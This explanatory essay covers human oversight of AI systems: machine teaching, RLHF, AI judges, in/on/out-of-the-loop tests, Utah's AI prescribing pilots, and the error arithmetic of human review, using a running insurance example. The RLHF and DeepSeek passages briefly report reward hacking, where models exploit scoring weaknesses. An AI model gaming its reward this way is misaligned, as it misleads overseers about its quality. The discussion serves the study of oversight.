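Machine teaching puts a person who knows the subject in charge of teaching the model. An experienced fraud investigator, for example, may already know what the model is missing. Simard and colleagues, then at Microsoft, define machine-teaching research as work to make the teacher more productive, whereas machine-learning research tries to improve the learning algorithm. Other researchers use the term for the mathematics of choosing the best examples for a particular algorithm.

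In Simard and colleagues' version, the teacher selects examples as well as labeling them, defines how labels relate to one another, and suggests features for the model to use. The teacher can also break a difficult idea into simpler ones and train a small model for each.

The process runs in a loop. The investigator searches the unlabelled files for a claim that the model gets wrong, using filters they devise, such as "burglary, no forced entry, low fraud score". They add the claim to the training set with the right label, and the program retrains the model. If the new model gets every training example right, the investigator looks for another error. If not, either a label is wrong, and the investigator corrects it, or the model has no feature that separates the claims it confuses. For example, two burst-pipe claims might have identical features although one customer bought the policy two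 days before the leak. The investigator would then add a feature for the number of days between purchase and loss.

This suits concepts that change as people work on them. Simard and colleagues imagine a teacher who labels web pages about gardening, includes botanical gardens, and later decides they don't belong. With simple yes-or-no labels, the teacher would have to find and relabel all those pages. If "botanical garden" had its own label from the start, the teacher would only have to change how it relates to the "gardening" label. The insurer could likewise keep "storm damage over old damp" as a separate label until it decides how much of such damage to pay for.

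Expert time is the main expense. An adjuster can label 40 claims in an eight-hour day at 12 minutes each, while an investigator searching for the same time might find only ten worth adding. Those ten could be more useful if they expose a fraud that the model has never recognised. Simard and colleagues advise against the method where labels are abundant or the data need no human interpretation, as in predicting which advertisements people will click on. Their position paper draws on Microsoft's experience with its own products and includes no controlled comparison with active learning.

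Part of their argument is also dated. They hoped that tens of millions of subject experts would teach specialised models, but an expert can now achieve part of the same result by describing a task to a large language model. The expert still has to know which cases to describe and which to check.

A model's errors can be hard to detect from the training set, because the investigator chose the examples and they don't resemble the daily mix of claims. A model may get every training example right and still do badly on new claims, so the insurer needs to test it on a separate random sample. If the same kind of error keeps appearing after several rounds of added examples, the investigator has probably misidentified the missing feature.

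Some programs draw conclusions from the teacher's choices. Such a program might treat a claim as especially informative because an expert picked it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* warns that the benefit of doing this can disappear if people don't teach in the way the program assumes, for example if the investigator just took the first ten files in the drawer.

### Preference learning

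Some tasks have no single right answer to use as a label. Suppose the insurer wants a language model to write the letters that explain its settlements. An adjuster might struggle to write the ideal letter, or to decide whether a draft deserves six or seven out of ten, but can usually tell which of two drafts is better. Preference learning trains a model on such comparisons. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

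RLHF is hard to place in an order based on how much control people have. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) classes it as interactive machine learning because human feedback shapes the model's behaviour. But developers usually decide which drafts people compare, and those people never see how the model changes, so their position is closer to that of the adjuster who labels whatever the software sends.

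The procedure begins with the language model writing two letters, A and B, for the same claim, and an adjuster picking the better one. After many such comparisons, the insurer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each letter a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Only the difference between them matters, so adding 5 to both would not change the probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73.

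The adjuster's choice then shows how good that prediction was. The reward model is trained to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer the adjuster chose.

| The adjuster prefers | Probability given to that answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Letter B | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss. If it could change the scores directly, with a step size of 0.1, a preference for A would move them from 2.0 and 1.0 to about 2.03 and 0.97. A preference for B, which is less likely given these scores, would move them almost three times as far, to about 1.93 and 1.07.

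In the last stage, the language model writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring letters more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from the original, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for letters similar to those that people compared. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, omits the separate reward model and applies a version of the same formula to the language model.

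If each comparison takes three minutes, 10,000 of them take 500 hours. Ranking several answers at once saves some of that time, because a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors had helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by ranking four to nine answers at a time.

The formula also gives each letter one score, which assumes that everyone shares the same standard, and they may not. If 73% of adjusters always prefer the short letter and 27% always prefer the detailed one, the reward model learns the same score difference of 1 as it would from a group who all mildly prefer the short one. It pushes the language model towards short letters, and the minority's reasons are lost. The insurer would have to record who made each comparison to notice this.

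A more general danger is that the language model learns to write letters that score well with the reward model but that people don't find any better. Its letters might grow steadily longer and more apologetic because adjusters slightly favoured apologies in the early comparisons. The warning sign is that average scores keep rising while adjusters who compare old and new letters, without knowing which is which, no longer prefer the new ones.

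### How far AI has replaced human judges

Developers looked for substitutes for human judgements because of the 500 hours. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers published Constitutional AI, a method in which people wrote a list of principles and a language model judged which of two answers followed them better. The researchers used these AI judgements to train for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

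By 2025, some training no longer needed a person or an AI model to judge individual answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one example in its January 2025 paper on the R1 model. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. A program checked each final answer or ran the code, and rewarded correct results. The model's success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

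R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples that human annotators had helped to tidy. It also trained reward models for questions whose answers a program can't check. According to its fuller account in *Nature* later that year, another DeepSeek model generated the comparisons used to train the reward model for helpfulness. The company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use made R1 more likely to exploit weaknesses in the scoring.

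Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, took a similar approach with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Automatic checks covered tasks with verifiable answers. For open-ended writing, the model compared its own answers against a set of criteria, some written by the company's staff. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document on how they should behave. The company said Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

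These are developers' accounts of their own methods, and they don't establish how much judging people still do overall. Companies with closed models publish little about this. In mathematics and code, R1-Zero improved greatly without any person judging its answers. People still judge some answers to open-ended tasks, but AI models now make many of the comparisons that contractors made in 2022.

People still decide what counts as good by writing the principles, choosing the tasks and designing the tests. Each of these choices now affects far more training examples than a single label did. Suppose the insurer replaces its 10,000 human comparisons with an AI judge and a two-page guide to good letters. If the insurer asks for "reassuring" letters in the guide but forgets to require the reason for a reduced payment, the AI judge may favour letters without that reason in thousands of comparisons.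 An automatic check for the right sum would pass a letter that has the right sum but a false explanation.

Spot checks are the main way to discover this, but small ones miss a lot. An adjuster who reads 50 random letters a week at three minutes each spends two and a half hours. If 2% of all letters are seriously wrong, the adjuster would find none of them in about 36% of weeks (0.98^50). Reading 150 letters a week would cut that to about 5% but would take seven and a half hours. Someone other than the guide's author should do the reading, since the author is likely to overlook the same things twice.

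### Is such training still human-in-the-loop?

Replacing human judges with AI during training doesn't affect whether there is a human in the loop in the operational sense. Even a million human comparisons during training would not involve a person in the decision on any particular letter. If an adjuster has to approve each letter before it goes out, there is a human in the loop in this sense, even if no person judged any training examples.

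The term is harder to apply for writers who reserve it for training. Automatic checking removes most of the labelling, but a written guide is still expert knowledge, which *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* counts alongside labels. Wu and colleagues would probably accept it too, because their definition requires integrating human knowledge and experience but doesn't specify the form. Under a stricter reading, in which people must respond to the model's examples or outputs, R1-Zero's training would not qualify.

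In the lifecycle sense, the guide, the choice of tasks and the tests all count as human involvement in the loop, provided that human input designed into the system continues after release. The adjuster's weekly reading of 50 letters would be enough if the adjuster can have the guide rewritten and the model retrained. If nobody reads the adjuster's notes, the letter-writing model has no human in the loop in this sense either.

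## Deciding whether a person is in, on or out of the loop

A company could advertise its process as "human in the loop" whether an adjuster has to approve every settlement letter or only reads 50 a week. Baum and Laux separate the two arrangements by asking what the process would produce if the person did nothing. In the first, no letter goes out until the adjuster acts, while in the second, the letters the adjuster doesn't read go out anyway.

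### The causal test

The test applies to one decision process at a time, such as settling a claim. A person is in the loop only if the process can never produce an effective output without them. The process doesn't need a person who is on the loop, but that person may be able to alter the process itself as well as a single output. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

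The word "effective" matters for sign-offs. The insurer's model may calculate a settlement of 400 euros before an adjuster opens the file, so in a sense an output already exists. But if the insurer can't pay until the adjuster clicks "confirm", the calculation has no effect until then, and the adjuster is in the loop, even if they confirm every claim without reading it. By contrast, a supervisor who watches automatic payments go out and stops none of them makes no causal difference to those payments. Baum and Laux still see value in the watching, because the supervisor would have stopped a bad payment.

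A person's position in a process can differ from their role in a single outcome. Suppose the supervisor stops one automatic payment of 400 euros and replaces it with one of 650. The supervisor was necessary for the claimant to receive 650, but is still only on the loop of the process, because the other payments don't depend on the supervisor. An insurer therefore can't prove that it has a human in the loop by pointing to a few settlements that a supervisor changed.

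The definition makes more sense if it is applied to the role rather than the individual, so that adjusters are in the loop if a claim waits until one of them acts. A literal reading would exclude every adjuster at the insurer, because if one is ill, another can approve the claim. Claimants are necessary too, since there would be no settlement without a claim, but it would be odd to call them humans in the loop. In Baum and Laux's scheme, the process runs from an input to an output, and the claimant supplies the input.

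The test is a proposal, and not everyone uses the words this way. For example, the European Union's expert group on AI defined both terms differently.

### Why approval and veto differ in kind

An older way to describe the division of work is the scale of ten levels of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. In the wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

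Baum and Laux argue that the step from 5 to 6 changes the person's causal role in kind, from in the loop to on the loop, although on the scale it is just one more small increase in the machine's authority. Usually nobody would notice the change. If the model proposes 400 euros for a damaged roof and an adjuster reads the file and agrees, the claimant receives 400 euros under either arrangement. The two arrangements differ when the adjuster does nothing, perhaps because they are ill or have too many other files.

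| What the adjuster does | If payment needs approval | If the adjuster has 24 hours to veto |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | The insurer pays | The insurer pays |
| Objects | The insurer does not pay | The insurer does not pay |
| Nothing | The claim waits | The insurer pays after 24 hours |

The last row determines the effect of a staff shortage. If payments need an adjuster's approval, a shortage delays them, and claimants will soon complain. If the adjuster can only veto payments, a shortage lets them go out unchecked, which the insurer might not discover for months. A longer veto period gives the adjuster a better chance to act, but even after a month, the claim is paid if nobody objects.

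An adjuster's screen can be misleading about whether the adjuster is in or on the loop. Suppose it has an "Approve" button, but the software also pays any claim that has waited for 48 hours. The adjuster then has only a veto, and is on the loop. Adjusters are also on the loop if the software instead refuses every claim after 48 hours, because the process still produces a decision without them. They would be in the loop if overdue claims went to another adjuster and stayed open until that person acted. Classifying a system therefore requires knowing what happens when time runs out.

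Baum and Laux present their test as a complement to the scale, which still captures differences that the test does not. An adjuster who chooses among five proposed sums and one who receives a single sum to confirm are both in the loop, but they are at different levels on the scale.

### Live, periodic and advance control

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control into three forms according to when the person acts: synchronous (live), asynchronous (periodic) and anticipatory (set in advance).

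Under live control, a person follows the system as it runs and can step in before an output takes effect. The person can step in after a delay. For example, control is still live if a supervisor can review the day's payments in the evening and stop any of them before the bank sends them at midnight.

Baum and Laux's example of delayed live control is a batch of decisions that an organisation releases only after review. This seems to conflict with their definitions, because if the batch cannot go out until somebody has reviewed it, the reviewer is in the loop. The example would fit only if the batch went out on schedule whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

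Under periodic control, a person reviews logs or samples afterwards and corrects the system's future behaviour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who did this for three months. 159 students chatted with an AI learning assistant, and the tutors read anonymised logs and commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments before they affected students, so the researchers updated the model with the comments only once during the study.

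The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure whether it made any difference. A redesigned interface helped with the repetition but not with the uncertainty, which Faas and colleagues attribute to how the oversight was organised. They classify the tutors as having periodic control. By the causal test, though, the tutors had good reason for their doubts. It is hard to say that they were on the loop in the weeks when their comments were only saved to a file, because those comments could not change anything the assistant told students.

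Control set in advance consists of limits that a person places on the system before it acts, such as a rule that the insurer's model may never settle a claim above 5,000 euros. Every design choice limits what a system can do, so Baum and Laux also require that the limits govern a live process in a particular setting and that the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. The insurer's operations director chose the confidence threshold once. That choice counts as control in advance if the director can look at the results and move the threshold, but it is only a design choice if nobody can revisit it.

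Of the three forms, only live control can change the decision on a particular claim. Periodic control and control in advance change how claims are decided, so they come too late or are too general to correct a mistake in an individual claim.

Baum and Laux's example of a partly self-driving car shows how one person can hold several positions. The car cannot set its destination without the driver, and it changes lanes only after the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for both. It reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing, with live control. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to intervene, but if the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within legal limits, they have control in advance.

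Someone who both works in a process and supervises it can have trouble supervising it well. An adjuster who has to finish 40 claims a day, for example, is badly placed to notice that the whole queue is going wrong. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent supervisor who looks at overall patterns or, where no such person is available, software that flags when the adjuster's decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

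### Out of the loop

Baum and Laux don't define "out of the loop", but their test extends to it easily. A person would be out of the loop when the process produces its output by default and nobody can alter that output in the period considered.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe an out-of-the-loop arrangement as one in which software observes and acts independently, "perhaps with some initial guidance from a human operator". That guidance could also count as control in advance, so the same operator could seem both on and out of the loop.

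A person can be out of the loop over a short period but on the loop over a longer one, so stating the period removes the ambiguity. For example, a spacecraft in low lunar orbit spends about 45 minutes of every two hours behind the Moon, where controllers on Earth cannot reach it by radio. The controllers are out of the loop during those 45 minutes, but they are on the loop over a whole day because they can send new limits each time the craft reappears.

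Almost any system has a human on the loop if the period is long enough, since somebody can eventually switch it off. The period should therefore end when the harm becomes hard to undo. If the spacecraft could hit the surface within ten minutes of an error, new instructions sent an hour later would not prevent the crash. For a payment to a fraudster, the period might end when the money leaves the insurer's account, and for an underpaid claimant, when the builder's bill falls due.

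### The insurer, process by process

The adjusters are in the loop for the 1,000 referred claims, provided that no time-out rule settles them.

For the other 9,000 claims, the answer depends on whether a supervisor can stop a payment, which the insurer has not yet specified. Suppose the insurer holds each automatic payment for 24 hours, during which a supervisor can stop it. The supervisor is then on the loop, with live control, because the test is only whether they could step in, however unlikely that is. At two minutes a claim, one supervisor could look at 240 claims in an eight-hour day, or 2.7% of the 9,000. The supervisor would still count as on the loop for the other 8,760 payments, which would go out unseen.

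For this reason Baum and Laux treat human oversight as more than a causal position. They define an overseer as someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a process, and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. The lone supervisor with a plain list of 9,000 payments probably wouldn't qualify. A list that put the largest payments first, or a warning that claims from one postcode had suddenly tripled, would make the role more realistic, especially if the supervisor could stop a whole batch at once.

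The supervisor's working hours also matter. If the supervisor has weekends off, a payment that enters the hold at six on Saturday evening goes out at six on Sunday evening with nobody there to stop it. The insurer therefore has a human on the loop only during the week, unless it counts the hold in working hours.

Without the hold, the insurer pays as soon as the model settles a claim, so people are out of the loop for that payment. Over several months, they are still on the loop for automatic settlement as a whole, because they can retrain the model or lower the limit on what it may settle. Complaints staff can also correct a settlement after payment, which is too late to affect the process if it ends with the payment but puts them on the loop if it includes a year in which the claimant can appeal. Even then, they rely on the claimant to notice the mistake.

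| Process | If nobody acts | Who could act, and their position |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a referred claim | The claim waits | Adjusters, in the loop |
| Settling an automatic claim, with a 24-hour hold | The insurer pays a day later | Supervisor, on the loop (live) |
| Settling an automatic claim, without a hold | The insurer pays at once | Nobody, so people are out of the loop |
| Settling automatic claims over several months | Payments continue under the same model and rules | Data scientist and operations director, on the loop (periodic and in advance) |
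| Releasing a retrained model | The old version stays in use | Operations director, in the loop |

The operations director is in the loop for releasing a model, on the loop for automatic settlements in general, and out of the loop for a payment that goes out this afternoon without a hold. No single label accurately describes the director or the system, so a usable description has to name the process and the period as well as whether the person is in, on or out of the loop.

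### Utah's prescribing pilot

A person's position can also change as a system builds a track record. Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that Utah let an AI from Nolla Health begin issuing initial prescriptions for acne in October 2026, with three stages of physician review. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the software proposes a treatment.

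In a Utah program for AI-powered prescriptions, no prescription for the first 100 patients goes out without a physician's approval, so the physicians are in the loop. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as requiring two physicians to approve each one independently. If both approvals are necessary, either physician can block a prescription.

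In the next stage, which covers up to about 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. Physicians are no longer in the loop for issuing prescriptions. Their control is periodic, because a review can improve later prescriptions but happens too late to stop the one being reviewed.

In the last stage, physicians check only a sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a weekly check, while the company, quoted by ABC News, describes a monthly sample of 10%. The company says a physician will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated. A physician may therefore never see most patients' prescriptions unless something goes wrong or the patient sends a message, which the app allows at any time.

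These labels apply to issuing the prescription. The treatment lasts for weeks, and if a physician finds an unsuitable cream in the second stage, they can tell the patient to stop using it. The physician therefore has live control over the course of treatment, but with a delay. The accounts also differ on the length of that delay. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in this stage, while the company promises them at least weekly. A patient might therefore use the wrong cream for a day before a physician noticed if reviews are daily, or for seven days if they are weekly.

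People also control the software in advance. It can choose only from treatments that people have already approved, and it cannot prescribe oral medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company or the director of the state's AI office amend the pilot's protocol if all the parties sign. These limits meet Baum and Laux's condition because people can revise them while the pilot runs.

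According to the company, the pilot can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the software and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. State officials are therefore in the loop for each change of stage, although they take no part in prescribing. Their director told KSL that they also receive monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

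Loosening control in steps is sensible for a low-risk treatment, but 100 patients are too few to reveal rare harm. If one patient in 200 had a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would be 61% (0.995^100). The second stage is therefore an important part of the safety test, even though the software is already issuing prescriptions by then.

Utah has used the same sequence elsewhere. For a prescription-renewal system from the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then random monthly samples. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first stage and more than 99% in the second.

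The company behind the acne pilot says the first stage will last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The pilot began on October 5, so it could reach the last stage at the end of December 2026 at the earliest. The statement "A physician approves every prescription", which was true of the system in October, would then be false, so a description of such a system needs a date.

### Who holds authority

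A person can be necessary to a system without being in charge of it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on another pilot in the state, in which physicians still review the software's recommendations. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle called this "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". In the first five months, the physicians agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew a prescription. They had some authority because they could refuse the others, but the software had framed the decision before they saw it.

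*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* argues that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are actually AI-in-the-loop, meaning that a person controls the decision and the AI supports them. The paper reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people guide or correct it.

One of its examples is software that recommends videos. A person may flag an unsuitable video, or try to mislead the software with bad feedback. Either way, the software weighs the feedback and decides what to show next, so the AI is in charge.

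In the other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a painful knee injury. The AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may reply that relieving the acute pain matters more, or may change the prescription after realising that the patient never mentioned the diabetes. The physician is in charge and could treat the patient without any AI.

A comparison with the causal test, using these examples and two more from the paper, gives a mixed result.

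| Case | Who is in charge, according to the paper | The person's causal position |
|---|---|---|
| Video recommendations that people can correct | The AI | On the loop |
| A physician who receives warnings from an AI | The physician | In the loop |
| An investment adviser who uses an AI's analyses | The adviser | In the loop |
| Fraud detection in which an AI flags transactions and people confirm | The AI | In the loop, if nothing happens without confirmation |

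In the first three rows, the two vocabularies are almost reversed. The system the paper calls human-in-the-loop has a person on the loop by the causal test, and the systems it calls AI-in-the-loop have a person in the loop. A reader who moves between the two literatures could easily confuse their terms.

The fraud case is an exception. If a bank blocks a card only after an employee confirms the AI's suspicion, the employee is necessary, yet the paper treats the AI as in charge. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an employee who sees only the transactions the AI has flagged, and has little other information, can be necessary to every decision but have little influence over any of them. Whether a person passes the causal test and who has authority are therefore separate questions.

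A person's authority depends on who chooses the cases they see, whether they can depart from the software's proposal without permission, and who can change the rules. The insurer's adjusters can correct any sum, so they have authority over each claim referred to them, but they don't choose which claims are referred. If the insurer required a manager's signature for any change above 100 euros, an adjuster could still confirm a proposed payment of 400 euros but could no longer raise it to 650 alone. The adjuster would have less authority but would be just as much in the loop as before.

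Another check is whether the work would continue without the AI. The paper points out that the physician's would. If the insurer's model failed for a day, the adjusters could still settle 1,000 claims, but the other 9,000 would pile up. The paper allows for such mixtures. Well-defined automated tasks are expected, according to the paper, to sit inside broader ones that people control. For example, checking whether two drugs interact is a narrow task within medical diagnosis.

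The distinction also affects what the insurer needs to measure. The model's accuracy is a reasonable starting point for the 9,000 automatic settlements. For the 1,000 referred claims, an accurate model could still make the adjusters' decisions worse, so the insurer needs to measure the settlements that the adjusters and the model reach together.

Software can also supervise a person. Hobbs and Li describe a system on F-16 fighter aircraft that monitors the pilot's flying and takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up, to avoid interfering with the mission. By 2023 the air force had credited it with saving 13 pilots. By the causal test the software is on the loop, because the pilot flies without it until it intervenes. The software uses no machine learning. It can override the pilot for a few seconds, but the pilot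 remains in charge of the mission.

Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a machine from people who can form it only through the machine. A judge who receives a risk score can still assess the case from the evidence, but a surgeon whose display colours different kinds of tissue may be unable to find the edge of a tumour without it. Both are in the loop, but the surgeon is less able to notice when the machine is wrong. At the insurer, an adjuster who has the original photographs is like the judge, while one who receives only the model's estimate of the damaged area is more like the surgeon.

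None of this shows how much a person's contribution can change the result. Chiodo and colleagues examine that question in their computational account of human input.

### What speaks for each arrangement

Time is usually the first constraint, because a person can approve an action only if they can understand the case before the system has to act. Hobbs and Li recommend human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a flight path, and on-the-loop supervision where human decisions may be too slow and not every action needs approval. An adjuster can take a day to review a claim for a damaged roof, but emergency braking happens too fast for approval, so people can only set its limits beforehand.

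The staff time needed for review depends on how many claims people check. Requiring approval for all 10,000 claims would take ten times as many adjusters as the insurer has. Reviewing a random 1% of the automatic settlements afterwards would mean checking 90 claims a day, which would take 18 hours, or just over two adjusters. That is enough to discover a common error within days, but it would leave the other 99% unread.

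Late review is more acceptable when mistakes are easy to reverse. If the insurer underpays a claimant by 250 euros, it can send the difference next month, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster who has emptied the account. A cream that irritates the skin is usually a smaller problem than a harmful pill, which helps explain why Utah's pilot began with topical treatments.

Communication matters most for machines that operate far from people. Hobbs and Li consider an out-of-the-loop arrangement appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible. If a normally reliable link fails, a system that needs approval stops, while one that acts unless a person vetoes it carries on unsupervised. A claim in a queue can safely wait, but stopping could be disastrous for an aircraft in flight, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do when it loses contact.

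Baum and Laux, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the ironies of automation, warn against assuming that supervision is easier because the person acts less often. A supervisor has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part, and gets less practice at making the decisions they may suddenly face. An insurer that replaced approval with a veto would save adjusters' time, but the adjusters might become worse at spotting errors.

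An organisation can use different arrangements for different decisions. Suppose 400 of the insurer's 9,000 automatic settlements each day are refusals. A wrong refusal can leave a family under a leaking roof, whereas a slight overpayment costs the insurer a little money. The insurer could therefore require an adjuster to approve every refusal and keep the 24-hour hold for payments. This would take another 80 hours of work a day, or ten more adjusters. The insurer could then truthfully tell every refused claimant that an adjuster had approved the decision, but it could not tell claimants paid automatically that anyone had looked at theirs.

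## Testing whether the person changes the outcome

An insurer that requires an adjuster to approve every refusal has put a person in the loop, but claimants benefit only if adjusters block wrong refusals and approve correct ones. The insurer can tell from the software's design whether an adjuster's answer could change the result. It has to measure whether adjusters' answers do change results and whether those changes are improvements.

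### Whether the person's answer could matter

Chiodo and colleagues approach the design question with an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with whatever answer it gets. In their model, the software is the program and the person is the oracle. Despite the name, the person may be wrong. They may be tired, change their mind or toss a coin, and different people may answer on different days. The developer can't predict the answers (otherwise they could have programmed them), so they can only decide when the software asks and what it does with the answer.

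An analyst can analyse a design without studying the person. Each question divides the program's possible future into branches, one for each answer. Chiodo and colleagues call the question a real query if the branches don't all lead to the same set of possible outputs. If an insurer's software asks an adjuster whether a storm or a falling tree damaged a roof, and pays 400 euros either way, the question is not a real query. It would be one if "storm" led to 400 euros and "tree" to 650. The person may also be able to halt the program, but a halt without an output doesn't count as one of the possible outputs.

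The number of real queries gives three set-ups, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner for a driver.

| Set-up | Real queries | What happens in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The planner presents one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The planner presents several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one |
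| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The driver asks to visit a sibling, and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, choosing each question in light of the last answer |

In the last case, the planner might recommend the train or a different day. In the theory's terms, endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program makes one query and outputs the answer. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which it can make as many queries as it needs.

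Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the software is doing and gives the person another chance to correct it. The number of questions is only a rough guide, though, because a route planner could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 2^20 (about a million) routes, which no driver could read. Chiodo and colleagues also acknowledge that many small interactions may barely change the output and can tire the person.

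Software can also ignore or even reverse the answer a person enters on screen. The insurer could check for this by running a few hundred old claims through a test copy of the software, once with each possible answer. If the results never differ, the answer probably has no effect, although only an analysis of the program itself could prove it.

A person who has the power to intervene can change the outcome only if they have time to act. Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 as trivial monitoring, since the driver could take over but couldn't otherwise influence the software's decisions. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel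 0.02 seconds before impact.

### The dispute over a mandatory sign-off

Suppose an adjuster can press only "proceed" or "halt" on a proposed payment of 400 euros, and the money can't go out until they press "proceed". By Baum and Laux's test, this adjuster is in the loop, "however routine" the sign-off. For Chiodo and colleagues, this is trivial monitoring, because 400 euros is the only possible output. They equate trivial monitoring with an on-the-loop arrangement in which the person can only stop the process, so by their account the adjuster is on the loop.

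Baum and Laux's test depends on what happens if the adjuster does nothing, while Chiodo and colleagues' test depends on how many different results the adjuster's answer can produce. The two tests give the same result for an adjuster who has to set the sum, because that adjuster is necessary and can produce many results.

Leaving halts out of the count makes sense for a route planner, because a driver who rejects the route still has to find another. It makes less sense for an insurer, because never being paid is an outcome for the claimant, though much depends on what the insurer does after a halt.

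| What follows "halt" | By Baum and Laux's test | By Chiodo and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| The claim stays open without a decision | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| The insurer sends a refusal | In the loop | Endpoint action, with two possible outputs |
| Another adjuster sets a new sum | In the loop | At least one real query |

A description of a sign-off should therefore state whether the process waits for it and which results it can produce. Neither account treats the sign-off as proof of protection. Baum and Laux write that someone who approves everything without judgement isn't overseeing anything. Chiodo and colleagues see being able to halt the process as a crucial safety role, but they expect people who can only proceed or halt to be especially prone to fatigue and to lack the courage to stop it.

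### How review can add errors

When the design lets adjusters change the result, they can also make it worse. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a claim, their effect on the error rate depends on three numbers. The model is wrong on a share e of claims, and adjusters correct a share c of those errors, which leaves errors on e(1 − c) of claims. Adjusters also wrongly overturn a share f of the model's correct decisions, which adds errors on (1 − e)f of claims.

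Error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an insurer's model is wrong on 5% of claims, and the adjusters who review its decisions catch 60% of its errors but overturn 4% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 claims, the model gets 500 wrong. The adjusters catch 300 of these and miss 200. They also overturn 380 of the 9,500 correct decisions. The insurer ends up with 580 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to 5.8%, even though the adjusters caught most of the model's errors.

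Review reduces errors only if the adjusters correct more wrong decisions than they overturn correct ones, or ec > (1 − e)f. For these adjusters, the model has to be wrong on more than 6.25% of the claims they see. If it were wrong on only 1%, they would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of its correct decisions for review to help. Better models therefore make blanket review harder to justify, at least on this measure.

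The result depends on which claims the insurer refers to adjusters. Suppose the 1,000 referred claims contain 300 of the 500 errors. The adjusters would miss 120 of these and overturn 28 correct decisions, leaving 148 errors among the referred claims and 200 among the rest. The table is based on three minutes for a yes-or-no check and 12 for a full assessment.

| Claims reviewed | Errors afterwards | Error rate | Adjusters' time per day |
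|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5.0% | None |
| All 10,000 | 580 | 5.8% | 500 hours |
| The referred 1,000 | 348 | 3.5% | 50 hours |

At three minutes per claim, checking everything would take about 63 adjusters on eight-hour shifts and produce the worst result. Checking only the 1,000 referred claims would take six or seven. A full 12-minute assessment of those claims would take 25, but adjusters would probably catch more errors than in three minutes. The insurer should measure c and f at both speeds before it cuts the time per claim.

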